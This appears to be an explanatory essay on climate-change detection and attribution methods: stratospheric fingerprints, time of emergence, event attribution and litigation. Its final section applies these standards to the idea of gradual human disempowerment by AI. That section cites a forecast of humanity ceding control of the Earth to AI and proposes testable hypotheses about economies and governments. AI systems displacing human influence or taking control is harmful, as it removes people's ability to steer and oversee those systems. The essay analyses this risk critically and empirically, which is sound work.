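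Results for the sun and volcanoes changed the most. In the September paper, Li and Li detected natural forcings in some regions with one method but not with another. In Eurasia the whole interval was below zero, which would mean that temperatures there had moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. Li and Li suggest that the signal is too weak to estimate over such a large and varied area. Ribes and colleagues had warned about this kind of result.

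The September paper also repeats the global analysis for periods that begin in 1951 and end with each IPCC report. With the new method and data up to 1990, Li and Li could already attribute warming to human influence, which Wigley and Barnett declined to do that year. With a more common method, Li and Li could not detect human influence until the period ending with the second report. Wigley and Barnett could not have done either calculation, because both methods use predictions from recent climate models.

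## Choosing where to look and how soon a signal shows

Most of the tests described so far looked for human influence in surface temperature. People live at the surface and have long measured its temperature, but that temperature varies a lot naturally and responds to many outside influences. Few people care about the temperature 40 km above the ground, but it gives a much clearer test of human influence.

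### Why carbon dioxide cools the upper atmosphere

The *troposphere*, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, extends to about 15 km and contains most of the weather. The *stratosphere* lies above it and extends to about 50 km. Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere but cools the stratosphere.

In the troposphere, carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation from below and sends some of it back down, so adding more carbon dioxide traps more heat. The stratosphere gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, and loses heat mainly through carbon dioxide, which radiates infrared. The air there is so thin that much of this radiation escapes to space. Extra carbon dioxide increases the heat loss while heating from sunlight stays about the same, so the stratosphere cools until the two balance again.

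In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple climate model to predict that rising carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere and cool the stratosphere. They doubled carbon dioxide from 150 to 300 ppm, then to 600 ppm. Each doubling produced this pattern, and the cooling grew stronger with height. Nobody had long records of the upper stratosphere at the time, so it took decades to test the prediction.

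A brighter sun should instead warm the upper stratosphere along with the troposphere, because the ozone and the ground would both absorb more sunlight. The table gives the main effect of each cause.

| Cause | Troposphere | Lower stratosphere | Above 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools | Cools strongly |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms for a few years | Warms briefly, and less with height |
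| Loss of ozone | Little change | Cools | Cools |
| Sulphate pollution | Cools | Little change | Little change |

Surface thermometers separate carbon dioxide from the sun less easily, because both warm the surface.

### Adding the layers above 25 km

Earlier fingerprint studies of the atmosphere stopped at about 25 km. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to about 50 km, using satellite measurements from 1986 to 2022 of six layers centred at heights from 3 to 45 km.

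The team took the predicted pattern from 32 simulations by nine climate models. For each year they calculated how closely the satellite data resembled that pattern, then fitted a trend to the results. To estimate the noise, they did the same with 4,050 years of control runs, which gave 109 separate 37-year trends with no outside cause. The signal-to-noise ratio is the satellite trend divided by the typical size of the control-run trends.

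| Layers in the test | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Troposphere only | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All six layers | 37.3 to 38.7 |
| Only the three layers above 25 km | 49.3 |

Adding the upper layers raised the signal-to-noise ratio about fivefold, because the signal there is large, with 1 to 2°C of cooling over the period, and the noise is small. Natural variations at these heights also tend to warm the tropics while cooling higher latitudes, or the reverse, whereas carbon dioxide cools every latitude. Physics World reports that sulphate pollution, eruptions and ozone changes also matter less there.

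The upper layers did even better alone than combined with the other three. This can happen because the team weighted the data by the predicted pattern without Hasselmann's optimising step, which gave the noisier lower layers too much weight.

Santer and colleagues calculate that, with a ratio near 38, the result would fail only if the models underestimated natural variability in the stratosphere by more than a factor of ten. The air above 25 km makes up only a few per cent of the atmosphere, but they could still detect the fingerprint, at a lower ratio, when they weighted each layer by its mass.

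The measurements are a weaker point. Only one research group produces suitable maps of temperature above 25 km, so no second team can catch its mistakes, as one can at Mauna Loa. The models also show significantly more cooling in these layers than the satellites measure. Santer and colleagues think errors in the assumed forcings are the most plausible reason. The mismatch makes the exact size of the human effect less certain, but the satellite trend is still more than ten times as large as the natural trends.

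A clear signal in the stratosphere also does not show how much the surface will warm. The stratosphere cools fairly directly in response to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, while surface warming also depends on clouds, water vapour and the ocean. Researchers can therefore use the stratosphere to identify the cause, but it is a poor place to measure the harm.

### A detectable signal by 1885

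*Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) estimates when scientists could first have detected human influence if today's models and instruments had been available in 1860. Nobody measured the stratosphere then, so the team used simulations in place of observations. Nine models simulated the years 1860 to 2024 using the estimated history of greenhouse gases, pollution, land use, eruptions and the sun.

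In their slides *On human fingerprints of climate change*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) show how they found the date when the human signal became detectable. Starting in 1860, they measured the trend in how closely the simulated temperatures matched the human fingerprint, first over 5 years and then over longer and longer periods. They compared each trend with trends of the same length in control runs. Natural swings partly cancel over longer periods but steady cooling does not, so the human trend eventually becomes clearly larger than those in the control runs.

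In the thought experiment, the signal became detectable by about 1885, after only 25 years of imagined measurements. With measurements from the northern middle latitudes alone, it would still have been detectable by 1894. *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, in Scientific American, puts the rise in carbon dioxide between 1860 and 1899 at about 10 ppm, so the rise by 1885 was smaller. From 2000 to 2024, it rose by about 54 ppm.

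In the same experiment, the human signal in the troposphere became detectable only in the second half of the twentieth century. It is harder to tell apart from natural patterns there. Freedman's *Scientists looked back in time to find the first signs* reports that scientists have generally dated the signal in surface temperature to the early to middle twentieth century.

The 1885 date assumes accurate measurements of the whole atmosphere, but weather balloons only began to provide global coverage in the 1940s, and satellites in the late 1970s. It also assumes that modellers have the history of forcings right, and that the models respond realistically and produce the right amount of noise. The team compared the models with modern observations and found no error large enough to change their conclusion. But if the models exaggerated cooling in the nineteenth century as they do for recent decades,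 the real signal would have taken longer to appear.

Scientists in 1885 would also have needed a reason to look for cooling high in the atmosphere. Arrhenius's work came in 1896, and Manabe and Wetherald didn't make their prediction until 1967. The 1885 date is an estimate of when the signal became large enough to find for someone who already knew what to look for.

### The same experiment with ozone

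Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for ozone in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, using 16 runs of one model and assuming modern measurements had been available from 1950. Human damage would have become detectable in the tropical upper stratosphere in 1957, almost 30 years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, because the better-known chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were not yet common.

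Policymakers usually follow *total column ozone*, the amount of ozone in the whole atmosphere above a place. This makes sense because it largely determines how much ultraviolet light reaches people. But between 1950 and 1960 its natural variation was at least twice as large as the human effect at every latitude, so someone who watched only the total would not have detected that effect. Similarly, an effect of AI might show up in a statistic that seldom changes for other reasons before it shows up in employment or wages.

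The choice of variable also matters when a cause weakens. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* proposes looking to the stratosphere for early evidence that emission cuts are working, because natural variability and the ocean's slow response can hide the effect of those cuts on surface temperature.

### Time of emergence

The years 1885 and 1957 are both *times of emergence*, dates when a signal passes a chosen multiple of the noise at a given place or in a given variable. Guan and colleagues used the first year in which the signal-to-noise ratio passed the 95% confidence threshold and stayed above it until 2000. Requiring it to stay there prevents a few unusual years from counting as emergence.

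Emergence can mean nearly the same as detection or something much stricter, depending on which noise the analyst uses.

Suppose the heaviest daily rainfall of the year in some region averages 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 10 mm from year to year. Climate change then raises the average to 55 mm. If the years are independent, a 30-year average has a standard error of 10/√30 = 1.8 mm. The rise is 2.7 times that, so analysts who know the old average well would detect it. But the rise is only half the year-to-year standard deviation. If emergence requires a rise of one standard deviation, the average would have to reach 60 mm. A longer record makes detection easier, but it does not reduce the variation between years.

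Other definitions are looser. In *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution*, Aru, Olonscheck and colleagues (2026) calculate the ratio of the human-caused trend at each place to natural variability over the same length of record, and use thresholds of 1 and 2. Noise that follows a bell curve exceeds 1 about a third of the time, so the lower threshold is easier to pass than a usual detection test. They found that models often underestimate how long the signal takes to emerge. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Study Provides Empirical Evidence of Human Influence on Regional Climate Change* (2026) reports that about 45 years of satellite data are enough to detect the signal in most regions, but that it has not clearly emerged in parts of the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic.

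### The Department of Energy report

These differences became part of a public argument in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five authors who doubt parts of the mainstream view. One was Ross McKitrick, the economist who had criticised Allen and Tett's regression method. The Department of Energy's *Climate* page lists, among the findings, that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe.

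Critics of the stratospheric fingerprint wrote that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, which did not appear to fit the expected human pattern. Santer (2026), in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, points out that this claim concerns only the lower stratosphere, and that the layers above 25 km show no such warming. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, explain that ozone loss caused part of the earlier cooling in the lower stratosphere, and that this cooling weakened as ozone began to recover. Climate models can reproduce this, so the objection fails.

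The larger dispute was about extreme weather. The authors wrote that it is "not currently possible to attribute changes in most extreme weather types" to human influence. They based this on a table in the IPCC's 2021 report that lists which climate signals have emerged and which the IPCC expects to emerge by 2050 and 2100. A signal has emerged for extreme heat in many regions, but not for river floods, heavy rain, drought, windstorms or tropical cyclones.

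In *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler argues that the Department of Energy's working group confused emergence with detection and attribution. Another chapter of the same IPCC report concludes that human influence is likely the cause of most of the observed increase in heavy rain over land. The working group had noticed the difference between the chapters, but explained it as different teams of experts reaching different judgements.

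The authors have not replied to their critics as a group. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, explains that after two environmental groups sued the department, court conditions prevented the authors from answering comments together or publishing a revised version. He defends the report as an attempt to broaden the discussion using mainstream research.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who was not one of the authors, did answer Dessler. In *Bunk from the Brink*, he argues that detection and emergence are the same concept when scientists study the past. He quotes the IPCC's definition of time of emergence, in which a signal is "statistically detected to emerge" from natural variability in a specific region. He also objects that Dessler invented a definition that requires the average to exceed the largest pre-industrial value. Dessler later corrected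 this, saying he should have used the standard deviation.

Pielke is right about the definition and about the overlap between the terms. The IPCC chapter with the table allows two tests for emergence. In the first, a signal exceeds a threshold, usually some measure of natural variability. In the second, which is close to ordinary detection, the distribution of an indicator becomes significantly different from that of a reference period.

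But Dessler is right that the table cannot support the Department of Energy's claim. A change in heavy rain can be too small to emerge in any one region but still be detectable across many regions together, because averaging reduces the noise. This probably explains much of the difference between the two IPCC chapters. *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*, by And Then There's Physics, makes the similar point that scientists can detect a trend and attribute it to people before it emerges.

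Pielke would add a qualification, so that the sentence says scientists cannot yet detect or attribute most such changes "with high confidence". That version is easier to defend, particularly for windstorms and tropical cyclones, where the IPCC has low confidence in attribution. The IPCC rates its conclusion about heavy rain "likely", the same confidence it had in 2001 about the cause of recent global warming.

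### When a test finds nothing

*Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), a response from more than 85 scientists, warned that a lack of statistically significant trends does not mean that nothing is changing. Pielke also disagreed with this, replying in *Science is Not Team Sport* that a lack of detection does mean that nothing is changing, because the IPCC defines climate change as a change that scientists can identify.

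Pielke had taken the opposite view in an earlier post, *What the IPCC Actually Says About Extreme Weather*. There he accepted that changes can happen without anyone detecting them, but argued that their practical importance cannot be large. The earlier view is better on the first point, because in the rainfall example the average has risen by 5 mm whether or not anyone has enough data to show it. With only ten years of data after the change, analysts would have about a 35% chance of detecting it.

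His argument about practical importance works for common events with long records, but not for rare ones. Suppose a destructive flood used to have a 1 in 50 chance each year, and climate change doubles that to 1 in 25. Over 30 years, people should expect 1.2 floods instead of 0.6. No one could reliably tell these rates apart using a single region's records, even though the expected damage would have doubled.

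## Comparing with a world without the cause

One region's records are usually too short to show whether a rare flood has become twice as likely. Modellers can get around this by using climate models to simulate the same years many times, with and without human influence. They can also use these simulations to study single events, whereas the regression methods described earlier deal with long-term changes over large areas.

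### Two sets of simulations

*Factual* simulations include the main forcings of the past: greenhouse gases, pollution, land use, the sun and volcanoes. *Counterfactual* simulations use the same model, sun and eruptions, but leave out the human forcings. (In a control run, the sun and volcanoes do not vary either.) Each simulation starts from slightly different conditions, so it produces its own sequence of hot and cool summers. Researchers compare how often an event occurs in the two sets.

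Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007), in *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate*, compared both sets of model results with twentieth-century temperatures. The gap between the two sets suggested that people had caused about 0.6°C of warming in fifty years. But the researchers warned against taking this figure directly from the comparison, because the models rely on similar estimates of past forcings and could share errors.

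To isolate one human influence, such as carbon dioxide, modellers should remove it and keep everything else. They have more often simulated one influence alone, which gives the same answer only if the effects of different influences add together without interacting. Hannart and Naveau (2018), in *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, point out that this assumption holds for temperature over large areas but can fail for rainfall.

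### Attributing a single heatwave

*Event attribution* is the study of how a cause, usually human influence, changed the chance or severity of a particular weather event. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), a history of the field for Carbon Brief, traces it to January 2003, when Thames floodwater was approaching Myles Allen's kitchen door. A forecaster on the radio said nobody could attribute such a flood to greenhouse gases, and Allen wrote an article asking whether that would always be true.

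In the summer of 2003, a heatwave killed an estimated 20,000 people in Europe. In 2004 Allen and two colleagues published the first formal attribution study of a weather event. They defined the event as a European summer more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, because 2003 was the first on record to exceed that threshold. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

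Suppose simulations give a heatwave a yearly chance of 1% without human influence (p₀) and 5% with it (p₁). Human influence has made it five times as likely. The *attributable fraction of risk*, a measure that climate scientists took from epidemiology, is

1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.80, or 80%

In 1,000 summers, we would expect 50 such heatwaves with human influence and 10 without it, so human influence accounts for 40 of the 50.

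Rare events make p₀ hard to estimate. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) puts the usual number of simulations at 10 to 100. If p₀ for a heatwave is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 simulated summers will contain one. Simple counting would then put p₀ at zero and the attributable fraction at 100%. Researchers therefore often fit a curve to the simulated temperatures and use it to estimate the chance of extremes that few or no runs reached.

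The fraction describes the risk of passing a threshold, so it does not give a share of the damage. One group estimated a fraction of about three-quarters for the rainfall from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, multiplied it by $90 billion of damage, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Critics objected that this treats a storm just below the threshold as harmless. Tandon reports that some of the group later advised against using the fraction this way.

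### Necessary and sufficient causes

In 2007 Allen and colleagues wrote that they would agree with two seemingly contradictory statements: that human influence played a substantial role in causing the 2003 heatwave, and that nobody can attribute a single weather event to human influence. The statements can both be true if "causing" means raising the risk and "attribute" means showing that the event would not otherwise have happened.

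Hannart and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity with the causal theory of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper. Pearl distinguishes between observing something and making it happen. Rain often follows a fall in a barometer, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | barometer falls) is the chance of rain when an observer sees the needle fall, and P(rain | do(barometer falls)) is the chance when someone pushes it down. Climate modellers set the forcings in their simulations, so they can measure the effect of an intervention, at least on the simulated planet.

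The theory separates two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessary causation* applies when the cause and the event both occurred. It is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause.
- The *probability of sufficient causation* applies when neither occurred. It is the chance that the cause would have produced the event.

Both are simple to calculate under two assumptions. Nothing that affects the event may also drive the cause, which holds in these simulations because modellers choose the forcings. Human influence must also never prevent a heatwave that would have happened without it. In the example,

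necessary: 1 − p₀/p₁ = 0.80

sufficient: 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.04

These numbers come from counting the 1,000 summers. Ten have a heatwave with or without human influence, 40 have one only with human influence, and 950 have none in either case. If a heatwave occurs in the factual world, the chance that it needed human influence is 40 out of 50. If a summer without human influence has no heatwave, the chance that human influence would have produced one is 40 out of 990. If human influence sometimes prevents heatwaves, both formulas give minimum values.

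For the 2003 heatwave, Hannart and colleagues calculated 0.9 for necessity and 0.007 for sufficiency. These figures illustrate the method but are imprecise, because the team chose p₀ and p₁ from wide, overlapping ranges.

They argue that necessity matters most for blame. Someone who fires a gun in an apparently empty place and hits a stranger a kilometre away is responsible for the injury, even though the shot was very unlikely to hit anyone. A government planning for the future also needs to consider sufficiency, because it wants to know what continued emissions will bring.

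### How the balance shifts for longer periods and trends

Sufficiency was low in the example because any single summer is unlikely to have an extreme heatwave. Over 30 years, if the yearly chances stay the same, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% without human influence and 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% with it. Necessity falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and sufficiency rises from 0.04 to 0.71.

Hannart and colleagues found a similar shift when they considered whether at least one heatwave like that of 2003 would occur in 200 years. Both probabilities were then about 0.8. They assumed that the chance of such a heatwave did not change from year to year, although the climate warmed over the period. They expected a more realistic calculation to lower the probability of sufficient causation, possibly by a lot.

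For a long warming trend, both probabilities can be high. Suppose simulations of a century show average warming of 1°C with human influence and none without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C in both cases. The observed warming is 1°C. The result depends on how much warming counts as the event:

| Event | Chance with human influence | Chance without it | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
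| Any warming | Almost 100% | 50% | 0.50 | Almost 1 |
| At least 0.5°C | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| At least 1°C | 50% | Almost 0% | Almost 1 | 0.50 |

Hannart and Naveau choose the threshold that maximizes p₁ − p₀ among those the observed change passed. This difference is the probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient. It suits trends better than extreme events. For the heatwave, it is only 0.04, although human influence was probably necessary.

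They applied the method to twentieth-century temperatures across six regions and nine decades, using factual simulations and simulations with natural forcings only. They put the probability that human influence caused the observed changes at 0.9999. The probability was 0.978 with the global average alone, so the pattern of warming added a lot of evidence. For changes in rainfall since 1979, it was only 0.43.

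The temperature result is strong evidence, but 0.9999 is too precise to take literally. It comes from a single climate model and the threshold most favourable to finding a cause. Hannart and Naveau also found that multiplying all the uncertainties by 2.4 would lower the figure to 0.95, the level the IPCC had given for its conclusion about warming since the mid-twentieth century.

### Attribution from observations alone

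Some researchers estimate the counterfactual without a physical model. Their approach goes back to the economist Clive Granger, who proposed that one quantity "causes" a second, in a limited sense, if knowing the first quantity's past improves predictions that already use the second's own past.

In *Granger-type attribution*, analysts use weather records to estimate how an extreme changes with a predictor such as global temperature, then use the fitted equation to estimate the extreme in a cooler world. Suppose a city's hottest day of the year has warmed by 1.5°C for each 1°C of global warming, and the planet has warmed by 1.2°C. In the statistical counterfactual, a 40°C day would be 1.8°C cooler, or 38.2°C.

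This method is fast, and errors in climate models do not affect it. But researchers cannot intervene on the cause as they can in a simulation. A falling barometer improves forecasts of rain, so it could pass Granger's test even though it does not cause rain. Similarly, if a city grew while the planet warmed, the equation could attribute heat from new roads and buildings to global warming. The equation also does not show why the planet warmed, and it needs a long record.

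World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes studies within days or weeks of an event, uses both approaches. It first uses observations to estimate how rare the event is and how that rarity has changed, then compares simulations with and without climate change. Agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone, because they have different weaknesses. Researchers who study society often have only observations.

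### Objections and replies

How an event is defined can greatly change the result. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve and warming shifts the whole curve. If a summer that used to occur once in 100 years becomes five times as likely, a once-in-10-years summer becomes only 2.7 times as likely and a once-in-1,000-years summer eight times as likely. The area and number of days chosen also affect the result.

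Hannart and colleagues reply that changing the definition changes the question, so different answers are not contradictory. That is correct, but a researcher could still choose the definition that gives the most striking answer. Basing the definition on the harm leaves less room for this. After a drought in South America ruined crops in 2022, for example, researchers studied soil moisture because it mattered most to farmers.

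Errors in the model are a harder problem, especially if they affect the counterfactual. In 2018, before Hurricane Florence reached land, a team forecast how climate change would affect it. The team later acknowledged that faulty simulations of the world without climate change had made the human effect look too large. For an unprecedented event, the modelled probability may be zero in both worlds, which makes the ratio meaningless.

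One response is the *storyline approach*, in which researchers take the weather pattern behind an event as given and ask how much worse climate change made the result. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021) relate this to the usual calculation in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*. The change in the risk of a heatwave equals the change in the chance of extreme heat under a given weather pattern, multiplied by the change in the chance of that pattern.

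For example, suppose a stationary area of high pressure occurs in 10% of summers without human influence and brings extreme heat in 10% of those, which gives the original 1%. With human influence, it occurs in 12.5% of summers and brings extreme heat in 40% of those, which gives 5%. The pattern has become 1.25 times as common and four times as likely to bring extreme heat when it occurs, which together make the fivefold rise. Scientists understand how warming adds heat to a given pattern much better than how it changes the patterns, so storyline researchers usually estimate only the fourfold increase. Their answer would be misleading if the pattern had become much rarer, and critics say the approach can lead researchers to find human influence where there was none.

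The methods can give very different numbers for the same event. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest at least 150 times as likely, while a team using a weather forecasting model estimated eight times. The attributable fractions are much closer, at 99% and 88%, and both imply that the heatwave probably would not have happened without human influence.

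Reliability also depends on the type of weather. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), which summarises a review of the field, reports the highest confidence for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain. Confidence is lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global models cannot simulate. The review recommends more studies that apply several methods to the same event.

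Published attribution studies also cover an unrepresentative set of extremes, because researchers tend to study disasters in places with good records and have studied heatwaves most. Carbon Brief found that climate change had made three-quarters of the extremes in published studies more likely or more severe, but that share may not hold for all extremes. The biased choice of events distorts this overall tally more than the result for any one event. An earlier National Academies report, described in Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*, suggested using objective criteria to choose events. Groups do publish findings of little or no influence. For example, World Weather Attribution concluded that climate change had played at most a small part in Madagascar's food crisis in 2021.

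### Use in court

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Hannart and colleagues compare this standard to a probability of necessary causation above one half, which the 80% in the example would meet.

That figure covers all human influence, but a lawsuit may concern one company. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, a Peruvian farmer sued a German utility over the risk of flooding from a glacial lake and asked it to pay about 0.5% of the costs, matching its estimated share of global industrial emissions. If the heatwave risk rose in proportion to emissions, removing a company's 0.5% share would lower the yearly chance from 5% to 4.98%. The probability that the heatwave would not have happened without that company's emissions would be only 0.4%. Courts also have to decide whether a company can be liable for a small share of a harm that many emitters caused.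 *The Law and Science of Climate Change Attribution* (Burger, Wentz and Horton, 2020) describes efforts to trace harm to particular emitters.

Courts have sometimes used attribution results, but have often decided climate cases on other grounds. In 2024 about 2,000 Swiss women won a case against their government at the European Court of Human Rights, with an attribution study as part of their evidence. In *Juliana v. United States*, an expert for the young claimants used the storyline approach. The government's expert replied that climate models could not connect global warming to individual injuries, because local factors such as forest management also mattered. Lloyd and Shepherd argue that this set the standard of proof too high, but the courts dismissed the case without settling the question.

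In July 2026 a Washington state judge allowed a lawsuit against oil companies over a woman's death in the 2021 heatwave to proceed. Her daughter brought the case, according to Clark (2026) in *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry*. The judge rejected the companies' argument that the family was trying to regulate global emissions, according to Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*. The ruling does not decide whether the companies' emissions caused the death.

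Some critics think the prospect of lawsuits has influenced the science. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* quotes Roger Pielke Jr. calling the latest National Academies review "institutionalized stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". The link to litigation is a good reason to settle the methods before anyone knows which side they will help, though it does not make a calculation wrong. In 2007 Allen and colleagues proposed a standard procedure that neutral government weather agencies could run, so that results would depend less on which experts each side hired. The National Academies were still calling for a common framework in 2026.

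## Stating what structural AI risk predicts

The climate tests described so far relied on predictions of how much would change, where and when. People who worry about gradual disempowerment have described how it might happen, but they have rarely made predictions this specific.

### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper suggests that being needed may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

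In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the same work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the spending power that leads companies to make what people want.

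Culture has depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with their community. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep harmful ideas in circulation without that limit.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army, police and courts, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and they would find it harder to resist.

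Losses in one system could spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it at the same time as it stops needing them.

### What each link still lacks

To meet attribution conditions like the IPCC's, each link in this argument needs a measured quantity, a direction, a size, a date, a pattern across places or groups, and a rival explanation to test against. The table gives a possible measure and a rival explanation for each link. Most of the measures come from *Gradual Disempowerment*.

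| Link | Possible measure | Expected direction | Something else that could cause the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces paid work | Labour's share of national output | Down, eventually towards zero | Offshoring, or firms with more market power |
| Households steer the economy less | Consumer spending as a share of output | Down | An investment boom |
| AI takes over cultural production | Share of popular content that AI creates | Up | None needed, since this measures AI use and not lost influence |
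| States need citizens less | Share of revenue from taxes on labour | Down | A deliberate tax reform |
| Losses spread between systems | AI's part in lobbying | Up | Any rich industry lobbying for itself |

Most of the links have a measure and a direction, but Kulveit and colleagues give no sizes or dates for them. They quote one dated forecast, from the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 humanity would cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That forecast dates the outcome but doesn't include which statistics should change first. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that, if some states hold back from AI, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have lost the most influence, which is the closest they come to predicting a pattern across countries.

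Labour's share of output is the best candidate for a test, because it has a long record and Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. But one of their charts shows wages rising at first and collapsing only shortly before full automation, so good wage figures in the early years would not count against the theory. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms combine people and AI, has a similar implication. Depending on how AI improves, firms in the model may replace people steadily, or the industry may switch all at once when production by AI becomes cheaper. Unemployment could also climb slowly and then jump.

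Evidence for one link does not establish the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in any route to catastrophe needs its own argument. A fall in labour's share of income would be evidence that AI is replacing work, but it would not show that governments had stopped listening to their citizens.

### A worked hypothesis about governments

The link between taxes and government can be turned into a full hypothesis. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a prediction that anyone has derived from theory:

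*Where AI reduces a government's dependence on taxes from labour, its policies will respond less to what citizens want. The fall will be largest where dependence fell most, and it will start only after adoption.*

Researchers can use tax records to measure the cause, as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages. They can measure the effect by comparing opinion polls with what governments later do. Suppose they collect 400 policy proposals in each country, half popular and half unpopular. If one country's government adopts 45% of the popular proposals and 25% of the unpopular ones, its responsiveness score is the difference, 20 percentage points.

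The hypothesis also needs an effect size and a deadline. For example, it could predict that within 15 years, responsiveness will fall by 10 points more in countries whose labour-tax share drops by at least 20 percentage points than in countries where the share barely changes.

With 15 countries in each group, sampling error alone gives the comparison a standard error of about 2.4 points. The study would detect a true difference of 10 points about 99% of the time, but a difference of 3 points only about a quarter of the time. Countries also change for country-specific reasons, so a real study would be noisier.

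These numbers determine what would count against the claim. If both groups changed by the same amount, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 5 points, which would rule out the predicted 10 but not a small effect. A fall that came mostly before adoption would also count against the claim.

A test of whether parliaments follow public opinion would be more reliable if it covered a broad sample of policies, not just AI policy. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites research showing that citizens have views on how fast AI should advance and how governments should regulate it. Researchers could check whether parliaments follow those views, but AI companies lobby hardest on these issues, so a gap between opinion and policy could come from lobbying rather than taxes.

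Polarisation and fiscal crisis could also make governments less responsive. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how unemployment caused by AI could lead to a fiscal crisis by reducing revenue from taxes on wages and spending while raising the cost of supporting people out of work. The three explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Governments affected most | Timing | Policies affected most |
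|---|---|---|---|
| Less dependence on labour taxes | Those that replace labour taxes with AI revenue, even if they grow richer | After the revenue changes | All kinds, including cheap ones such as civil liberties |
| Polarisation | Those with the most divided parties, whatever they tax | Can start before AI | Issues that divide the parties |
| Fiscal crisis | Those whose total revenue falls | After revenue falls | Policies that cost money |

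The best test would therefore be a country that collects a lot of revenue from AI and little from wages, but there may be few of these. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company supplies the AI, charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books the profit abroad. In this model, corporate tax raises almost nothing from that profit, while a levy on AI revenue raises much more. Without such a levy, many countries would lose labour taxes and gain little in return, which would probably lead to a fiscal crisis.

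### Evidence from states that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most rely on oil revenue. In the usual theory, rulers use oil money to buy the loyalty of the armed forces and to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens demands for democracy. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of what AI revenue could do.

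Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but do not test it. They also write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it does not fit the theory, which predicts that rulers will spend freely on their citizens.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and concluded that oil's most robust political effect is to help autocracies survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled the results of earlier studies and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, though the link varied considerably between regions.

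But countries with oil may differ from others in ways researchers have not measured. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such differences had biased earlier work. They followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil held back democracy, and most oil states had even become more democratic.

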